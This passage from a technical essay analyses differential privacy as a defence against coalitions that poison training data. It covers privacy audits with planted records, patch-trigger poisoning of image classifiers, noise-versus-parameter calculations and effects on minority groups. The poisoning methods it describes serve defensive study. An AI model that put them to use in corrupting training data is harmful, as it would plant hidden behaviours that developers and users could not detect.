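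When Ma and colleagues kept the number of altered points at 100 and raised the privacy budget ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker's loss fell and came closer to the theorem's limit.

### Measuring ε by planting records

Jagielski and colleagues used the group theorem to turn poisoning attacks into audits, which check how much privacy a training procedure provides. If δ = 0, k planted records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). So if someone plants k records and finds that an outcome becomes R times as likely, the procedure's true ε must be at least ln(R)/k.

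Their audit works as follows.

1. They train 500 models on the original data and 500 on data in which k copies of a planted record have replaced other records. They use these models to choose a test that separates the two groups, based on each model's output for the planted record.
2. They train another 500 models of each kind and count how often the test flags them.
3. They estimate the two probabilities cautiously, so that the final result holds with 99% confidence.
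4. They take the logarithm of the ratio and divide it by k.

If the test flags all 500 models trained with the planted record and none of the others, the cautious estimates of its true and false positive rates are 98.9% and 1.1%. The audit's lower bound on ε is then 4.54/k, the highest possible with 500 runs.

The measured ε depends heavily on the design of the planted record. A standard attack, which adds a white square to images and changes their labels, showed an ε of at most 0.11 on pictures of clothing, even though the test used clipping without noise and the theoretical ε was therefore infinite. The attack depends on long gradients, and clipping shortens them. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed a record that changes the model in a direction where the honest data vary little, so that even a small change is detectable. On the clothing images, this record gave ε values nearly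 four times as high on average.

Jagielski and colleagues also audited small neural networks, planting one, two, four or eight records and varying the clipping limit and the starting parameters. The table gives the highest value from these tests at each theoretical ε. The second dataset contains customers' purchases. A separate comparison on that dataset gave a slightly higher value, 0.46, at a theoretical ε of 4.

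| Theoretical ε | Measured, clothing | Measured, purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.80 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The measured values are lower bounds, so the true ε lies between them and the theoretical values. The last row shows that one planted record can have a perfectly detectable effect. An audit can yield 4.54 only if k = 1 and the test never makes a mistake.

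Most coalitions want far more than a detectable effect. In an audit, the planted record only has to change the model's output for that record enough to be detected over hundreds of training runs. Solanki and colleagues' coalition had to make the model mislabel nearly every image with the signal. This is why one record can be enough for an audit, while 50 images are too few to plant a signal under DP-SGD.

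Later audits have matched the theoretical ε in some settings where the auditor sees the model after every training step. When the auditor sees only the finished model, a large gap remains.

### Is the gap due to accounting?

For small budgets, most of the gap in the clothing experiments seems to come from the way ε summarises the privacy loss. At ε = 1, Jagielski and colleagues trained for 24 passes over 6,000 images, with σ = 5.02 and batches of 250. That is 576 steps at a sampling rate of about 4.2%, so γ√T is 1. By the Gaussian approximation from the fourth section, each planted record can shift the outcome by 1/5.02, or about 0.2 standard deviations, and eight records can shift it by about 1.6.

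If an auditor had a perfect attack with exactly this effect and ran the same test with 500 models of each kind, they would typically get an ε of about 0.24. Jagielski and colleagues measured 0.17. For the runs at ε = 2, the same calculation gives about 0.46, and the measured value was 0.39.

These rough estimates treat the planted records as additions, assuming that the images they replaced had little effect in the planted direction. They still suggest that the best attacks came fairly close to what any attack could have shown. The theoretical ε is several times higher because it also has to cover extremely rare training runs, which an audit with 500 models is unlikely to reveal. For a coalition of a few records with an ordinary goal, the Gaussian formula is therefore a more realistic guide than kε.

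### What clipping and the starting point hide

The highest measured values came from runs that started from identical or similar parameters. Neural networks usually start from random parameters, which can also hide a planted record. At a theoretical ε of 4 and the tightest clipping limit, the audit measured 0.89 when every run started from the same parameters, but only 0.08 when the starting parameters varied by the usual amount. Removing the noise raised the measurement only from 0.08 to 0.10.

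In these runs, the noise did little to hide the planted record beyond what clipping and the random start already did. This is probably because tight clipping keeps the model close to its starting point, so chance differences between starting points remain in the finished models and obscure the planted record's small effect. Accuracy on the training data was between 96% and 98% in all of these runs, so this protection barely reduced it.

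However, standard privacy calculations don't include any protection from a random start, and training doesn't always begin with one. A company that fine-tunes an existing chatbot starts from fixed parameters, which a coalition may be able to download. In that case, the results for identical starting points are more relevant.

Clipping alone can also hamper a coalition with a larger goal. In early MNIST experiments by Solanki and colleagues, a lower clipping limit raised the critical mass. But the audits show that attackers can adapt to clipping, so a company can't assume that it would hamper a better-prepared coalition as much.

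### Noise in many dimensions

Neither accounting nor random starts fully explain why 50 images weren't enough under DP-SGD. By the Gaussian formula, those images could have had a very large effect on some property of the model. But the coalition needed a particular effect, which was to make the network classify any digit with a patch as an 8. Learning this requires many parameters to change together, and DP-SGD adds noise to every one of them. A coalition can therefore change a model in a clearly detectable way without making it reliably behave as the coalition wants.

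The company has the same difficulty, because a network must also adjust many parameters together to recognise ships. Noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 44% at ε = 1. This probably explains part of the rise in the critical mass on that dataset, because a model that learns little from 50,000 honest photographs will also learn little from a few hundred false ones. The protection is most useful when the coalition's pattern is harder to learn than the honest one, and it could fail when the coalition's pattern is easier, as a fixed patch in the corner of an image may well be.

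### Stronger and weaker coalitions

The critical masses Solanki and colleagues found are probably higher than a determined attacker would need, because their coalition used simple signals that were not optimised against clipping and noise. Jagielski and colleagues gained a factor of almost four by choosing a record with clipping in mind, but their goal was detection, so the same gain may not carry over to planting a behaviour.

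Real coalitions may also do worse than simulated ones, in which every member follows the plan exactly. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines collectives whose members carry out the plan imperfectly. In some of its experiments, large coordination errors reduced the success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A collective could do worse than one half its size if its members' data contained four times as much noise.

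The 500 mattress voters might coordinate poorly, with some forgetting which questions to answer dishonestly and others misunderstanding which answer favours the mattress. One person who controls 500 accounts could avoid this by having a program cast identical votes from all of them.

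## What would it cost to bind a large coalition?

The privacy budgets in use today constrain a few dozen units at most, but a company could choose ε to suit a much larger coalition. Suppose n people contribute one record each, and the company wants to hold any share α of them to a group loss of 1. Such a coalition could raise a 10% probability to at most 27%. It has αn members, so the company needs

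$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The group loss for all n contributors is then nε = 1/α. For α = 1% that is 100, whether the company has a thousand contributors or a billion. More data normally makes private training more accurate, because the noise stays the same while the honest signal grows. Here the noise has to grow as fast as the signal, so extra contributors don't improve accuracy.

### How many results can the data choose between?

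A group loss of 100 for everybody limits how many different results the contributors could bring about, even if they all agreed. Suppose there are m possible models, and for each one there is some dataset that makes the company's procedure choose it at least half the time. Take any single dataset D. Replacing at most n records turns D into any of the others, so by the group theorem with δ = 0, training on D must produce each of the m models with probability at least ½e^(−1/α). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

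$$m\le 2e^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is called a packing argument. *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) uses one to show that the number of records a private procedure needs grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

For α = 1%, the limit is 2e^100, or about 5 × 10^43 models, which is roughly the number of ways to answer 145 yes-or-no questions. That is ample for picking a policy but very restrictive for fitting a large model. Those 145 answers could record only about four ten-digit phone numbers, while a model with a million parameters would have 2^1,000,000 versions even if each parameter had only two settings. The company can still choose among large, capable models, provided that it builds their abilities from other data.

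The argument fails when δ is above zero, because the group guarantee becomes vacuous before the group includes everyone. With 100,000 contributors, ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^(−9), this happens for groups of about 14% or more. Gaussian noise, however, also limits how much the output can reveal about the whole dataset. Bun and Steinke's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* proves that the output of a procedure with parameter ρ can carry at most ρn² nats of information about a dataset of n records, where one nat is 1.44 bits. If the company adds enough Gaussian noise to limit the shift from 1% of contributors to one standard deviation of the noise, the bound is 5,000 nats, or about 900 bytes. This includes information about patterns that the records share. If the records are independent of one another, the bound falls to ρn, which is less than a tenth of a bit for 100,000 people.

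### Voting on 100 sets of rules

Suppose the company drafts 100 sets of rules for its chatbot, and each of the 100,000 judges approves or rejects each set. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, can pick a winner privately. It draws one set at random and gives each set r, with q(r) approvals, a probability proportional to

$$e^{\varepsilon q(r)/2}.$$

One judge can change any count by at most 1, which changes each set's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The mechanism divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which also changes by at most that factor. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

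The mechanism favours popular sets strongly. At α = 1%, where ε = 0.001, a set with 60% approval has only 0.7% of the weight of a set with 70%. More generally, a set that trails the leader by s approvals has at most e^(−εs/2) times the leader's weight. With m sets, the probability of picking any set that far behind is at most m·e^(−εs/2). Setting this equal to e^(−t) gives the accuracy guarantee that Pai and Roth state in their survey. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the chosen set trails the leader by at most

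$$s=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}(\ln m+t)$$

approvals. Substituting ε = 1/(αn) and dividing by n turns this into a share of the judges:

$$\frac{s}{n}=2\alpha(\ln m+t).$$

For α = 1%, m = 100 and t = 3, the possible shortfall is about 15% of the vote. This is a new calculation, not a figure from the survey. If the most popular set has 70% approval, the company will pick one with at least 55% in 95 runs out of 100. The number of judges again makes no difference. Increasing the number of sets from 100 to 10,000 would raise the shortfall only to 24%. The size of the coalition matters most. Constraining the 500 mattress voters, who are 0.5% of the judges, would halve the shortfall to 7.6%, and constraining only 0.1% would reduce it to 1.5%.

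The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it covers the case where 99 rivals are just behind the leader. If the leader has 70%, one rival has 60% and the rest have 40% or less, the mechanism picks the leader more than 99% of the time. A coalition of 1% could raise a set's chance of winning from 10% to at most 23%.

The limit on the coalition still holds if, after the vote, the company tunes the chatbot to follow the chosen rules, using examples its own staff write. But the limit doesn't cover the drafting of the rules. If the mattress voters could get a clause about mattresses into all 100 sets, they wouldn't need to win the vote.

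An experiment with a weaker privacy budget also suggests that small choices can be made privately with little loss. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private data to decide how much of each public dataset to include in pretraining. At ε = 1, the private method often found nearly the same proportions as the non-private one, and the resulting models performed about equally well. With the Enron emails, using private data for this choice helped more than reserving it for fine-tuning.

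### Training a million parameters

Suppose the company instead trains on the judgements directly with DP-SGD, and wants to hold 1% of the records to a shift of one standard deviation. By the Gaussian approximation from the fourth section, αn added records can shift the outcome by αnγ√T/σ, so the company needs

$$\sigma=\alpha n\gamma\sqrt T.$$

In the example run by Abadi and colleagues, with γ = 1% and T = 10,000, this raises σ from 4 to 1,000.

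The strongest signal that the data could possibly send comes from n records whose clipped gradients all have full length and point the same way. Measured in clipping limits, each step then adds nγ to the sum on average, and T steps add nγT. The noise has a standard deviation of σ√T along each direction after T steps. With d parameters there are d such directions, so the noise as a whole has a length of about σ√T·√d. The ratio of the two is

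$$\frac{n\gamma T}{\sigma\sqrt{Td}}=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt d}.$$

For α = 1% and a million parameters, the ratio is 0.1, so the noise would move the model ten times as far as the data would, even if every record's gradient pointed in the same direction. Honest gradients rarely align that well, so the real ratio would be lower. This calculation is also new, and it is rough because it adds up the steps, whereas in real training later steps correct some of the earlier noise.

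| Trained parameters | Ratio, α = 1% | Ratio, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The number of records, the batch size and the number of steps all cancel out. The noise and the strongest signal have the same length when the model has 1/α² parameters, which is 10,000 for α = 1%.

Theory gives a similar picture for the worst case. *The Power of Sampling* (2021) proves that for some convex problems, the kind with a single valley to descend into, any private method must have an error of at least the order of

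$$\min\left(1,\frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\right),$$

where 1 stands for the largest possible error. With nε fixed at 100 and δ = 10^(−6), the second expression reaches 1 at about 700 parameters, if the omitted constants are equal to 1. Beyond that, no amount of data rescues the worst case.

Fine-tuning may be much easier than the worst case, because the noise does harm only in directions that affect the model's behaviour. Along any single direction, the strongest signal is still 100 times as large as the noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, found that a few directions account for most of the gradients when a language model is fine-tuned. They also proved that the error for convex problems needn't depend on d at all if the gradients are small enough outside their main directions. For example, suppose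 the part of each gradient outside the k most important directions shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Then their bound is on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At nε = 100 and δ = 10^(−6), this is about 0.11, again ignoring constants, on a scale where 1 is the furthest the starting model could fall short of the best one.

A company can also restrict training to the most important directions. The method in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* first makes one private pass over the data to find the main directions in which the parameters move. In the second stage it adds noise only along those directions, which cuts the number of noisy directions by several orders of magnitude. With noise strong enough to constrain 1% of contributors, however, the first stage would mostly record noise. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation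 for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) notes that noise makes the main directions of a gradient stand out less. The company would probably have to use public data to find the directions, which the subspace method also allows.

### What strong privacy costs language models today

Nobody has trained a language model with a privacy budget close to this strict. If VaultGemma's dataset has 12.7 billion sequences, limiting a coalition that controls 1% of them to one standard deviation would take a noise multiplier of about 1.6 million, compared with the 0.614 that Google used. Even at 0.614, the noise reduced accuracy. *VaultGemma* reports that the model answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a test of easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Google says VaultGemma performs about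 as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

More computing power doesn't always help. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computation sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the privacy budget, ε, or the dataset grew too. Neither option works for a company that constrains a fixed share of its contributors, because it has to shrink ε as the dataset grows.

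*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) separated the effects of clipping and noise in fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on one of the paper's tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | No privacy | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
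| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 79% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 87% | 86% | 74% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 54% | 64% | 32% |

Clipping did almost no harm, so the noise caused the drop in performance. Better settings might reduce the drop, since private training works best with large batches and these runs used batches of 64. Li and colleagues point to earlier language models that, with private training at ε between 2 and 6, performed almost as well as models trained without privacy. But Noor and colleagues would have needed an ε about 4,000 times smaller than 5 to limit the group privacy loss to 1 for a coalition controlling 1% of the roughly 83,000 training examples.

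The noise provided more protection than the group theorem guarantees. Noor and colleagues planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data up to 50 times each, then tried to extract them from the models. With clipping alone, the Llama model reproduced every value that had been planted 50 times. With noise at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any, although the theorem's bound is vacuous for groups of four or more records.

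The same effect stops a model from learning true facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The effect is the same whether the 60 copies come from a coalition or from 60 honest people who know the capital.

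When a private model fails to learn something, it may make false claims about it instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and checked each claim against the real article. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. On science topics the loss was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

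Ramesh and colleagues think the noise spreads a model's predictions across more possible next words, which gives wrong continuations more probability. The private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but produced more false claims. Comparisons that use only perplexity, including some in the fifth section, may therefore understate how much privacy degrades a model.

VaultGemma also made more false claims than Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles, scored 39.1%.

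### Conspiracies and sincere minorities

The group theorem applies equally to conspiracies and sincere minorities. Suppose 500 of the company's 100,000 judges speak Welsh, and all of them, without any prior agreement, rightly mark down answers with a certain grammatical mistake. The theorem limits their influence exactly as it limits that of the 500 mattress voters.

The limit applies even where nobody disagrees with the minority. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) considers two populations that are identical except for the correct answer to one rare kind of question. Datasets from the two differ only in the few records about that question, so a private procedure can't treat them very differently. Suppose the company wants its chatbot to adopt a Welsh rule at least two thirds of the time if the Welsh speakers favour it, and at most one third of the time if they oppose it.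 With δ = 0, the group theorem then requires

$$\tfrac23\le e^{k\varepsilon}\cdot\tfrac13,$$

so the speakers' group loss must be at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the company has chosen ε to constrain 1% of its judges, 500 speakers have a group loss of only 0.5. The chatbot can't reliably learn Welsh grammar from them, although no other judge has an opinion on it.

One reply is that the limit is at least impartial, since it is the same for any two groups of equal size and the company doesn't have to decide whose opinions are sincere. If the company exempted minorities it trusted, the mattress voters would have a reason to pose as one. Large groups also keep their influence, so a widely held view can still prevail. A group with a share s of the contributors has a group loss of s/α, so when α is 1%, a tenth of the contributors have a group loss of 10 and could make an outcome up to 22,000 times as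 likely.

This reply is convincing for a vote on a single policy, where a group of 0.5% would expect little influence anyway. It is weaker for a chatbot that answers many different questions. English speakers lose little if the company ignores any 500 of them, because thousands of others teach the chatbot the same grammar, but if it ignores the Welsh speakers, the chatbot has nobody else to learn Welsh from.

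The company could train a separate model on the Welsh speakers' judgements and constrain 1% of that group, or five people. The speakers as a whole would then have a group loss of 100. But a dishonest group of 50 would make up a tenth of the smaller dataset, and each record would need 200 times the budget it had before. Separate models also may not help much when privacy is strong. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately generally reduced the differences in quality between groups, but under strong privacy the results were less accurate overall and worse for the minority when the groups differed in size.

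### Accuracy for small groups

Private training can harm small groups at much looser privacy budgets too. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), finds that the error due to privacy falls as a group's share of the data rises. It also identifies clipping as a separate cause.

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows how clipping can let a larger group override a smaller one. In its simplest example, 60% of the data points are near 0 and 40% are near 1, and the procedure has to estimate the average, 0.4. It keeps lowering the clipping limit to match typical gradients, and the majority's gradients become tiny as the estimate approaches 0. Every point's gradient is then clipped to the same tiny size, however far the point is from the estimate. The larger group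 therefore sets the direction of every step, and the estimate ends at 0.

Zhao and colleagues stop the clipping limit from falling below a set minimum. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than ten percentage points over the shrinking limit and by five over a fixed one. One of the datasets had about 600 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. The minimum would probably also help a coalition, because a coalition's records, like a minority's, have long gradients when they contradict the majority's.

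*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), however, discusses earlier work that blames the unequal losses mainly on developers who reuse training settings chosen for non-private models. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) tested private random forests and found that some privileged groups lost the most accuracy. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that private language models favored stereotyped sentences less when scoring them, but that this improvement didn't consistently extend to the text they wrote or the questions they answered.
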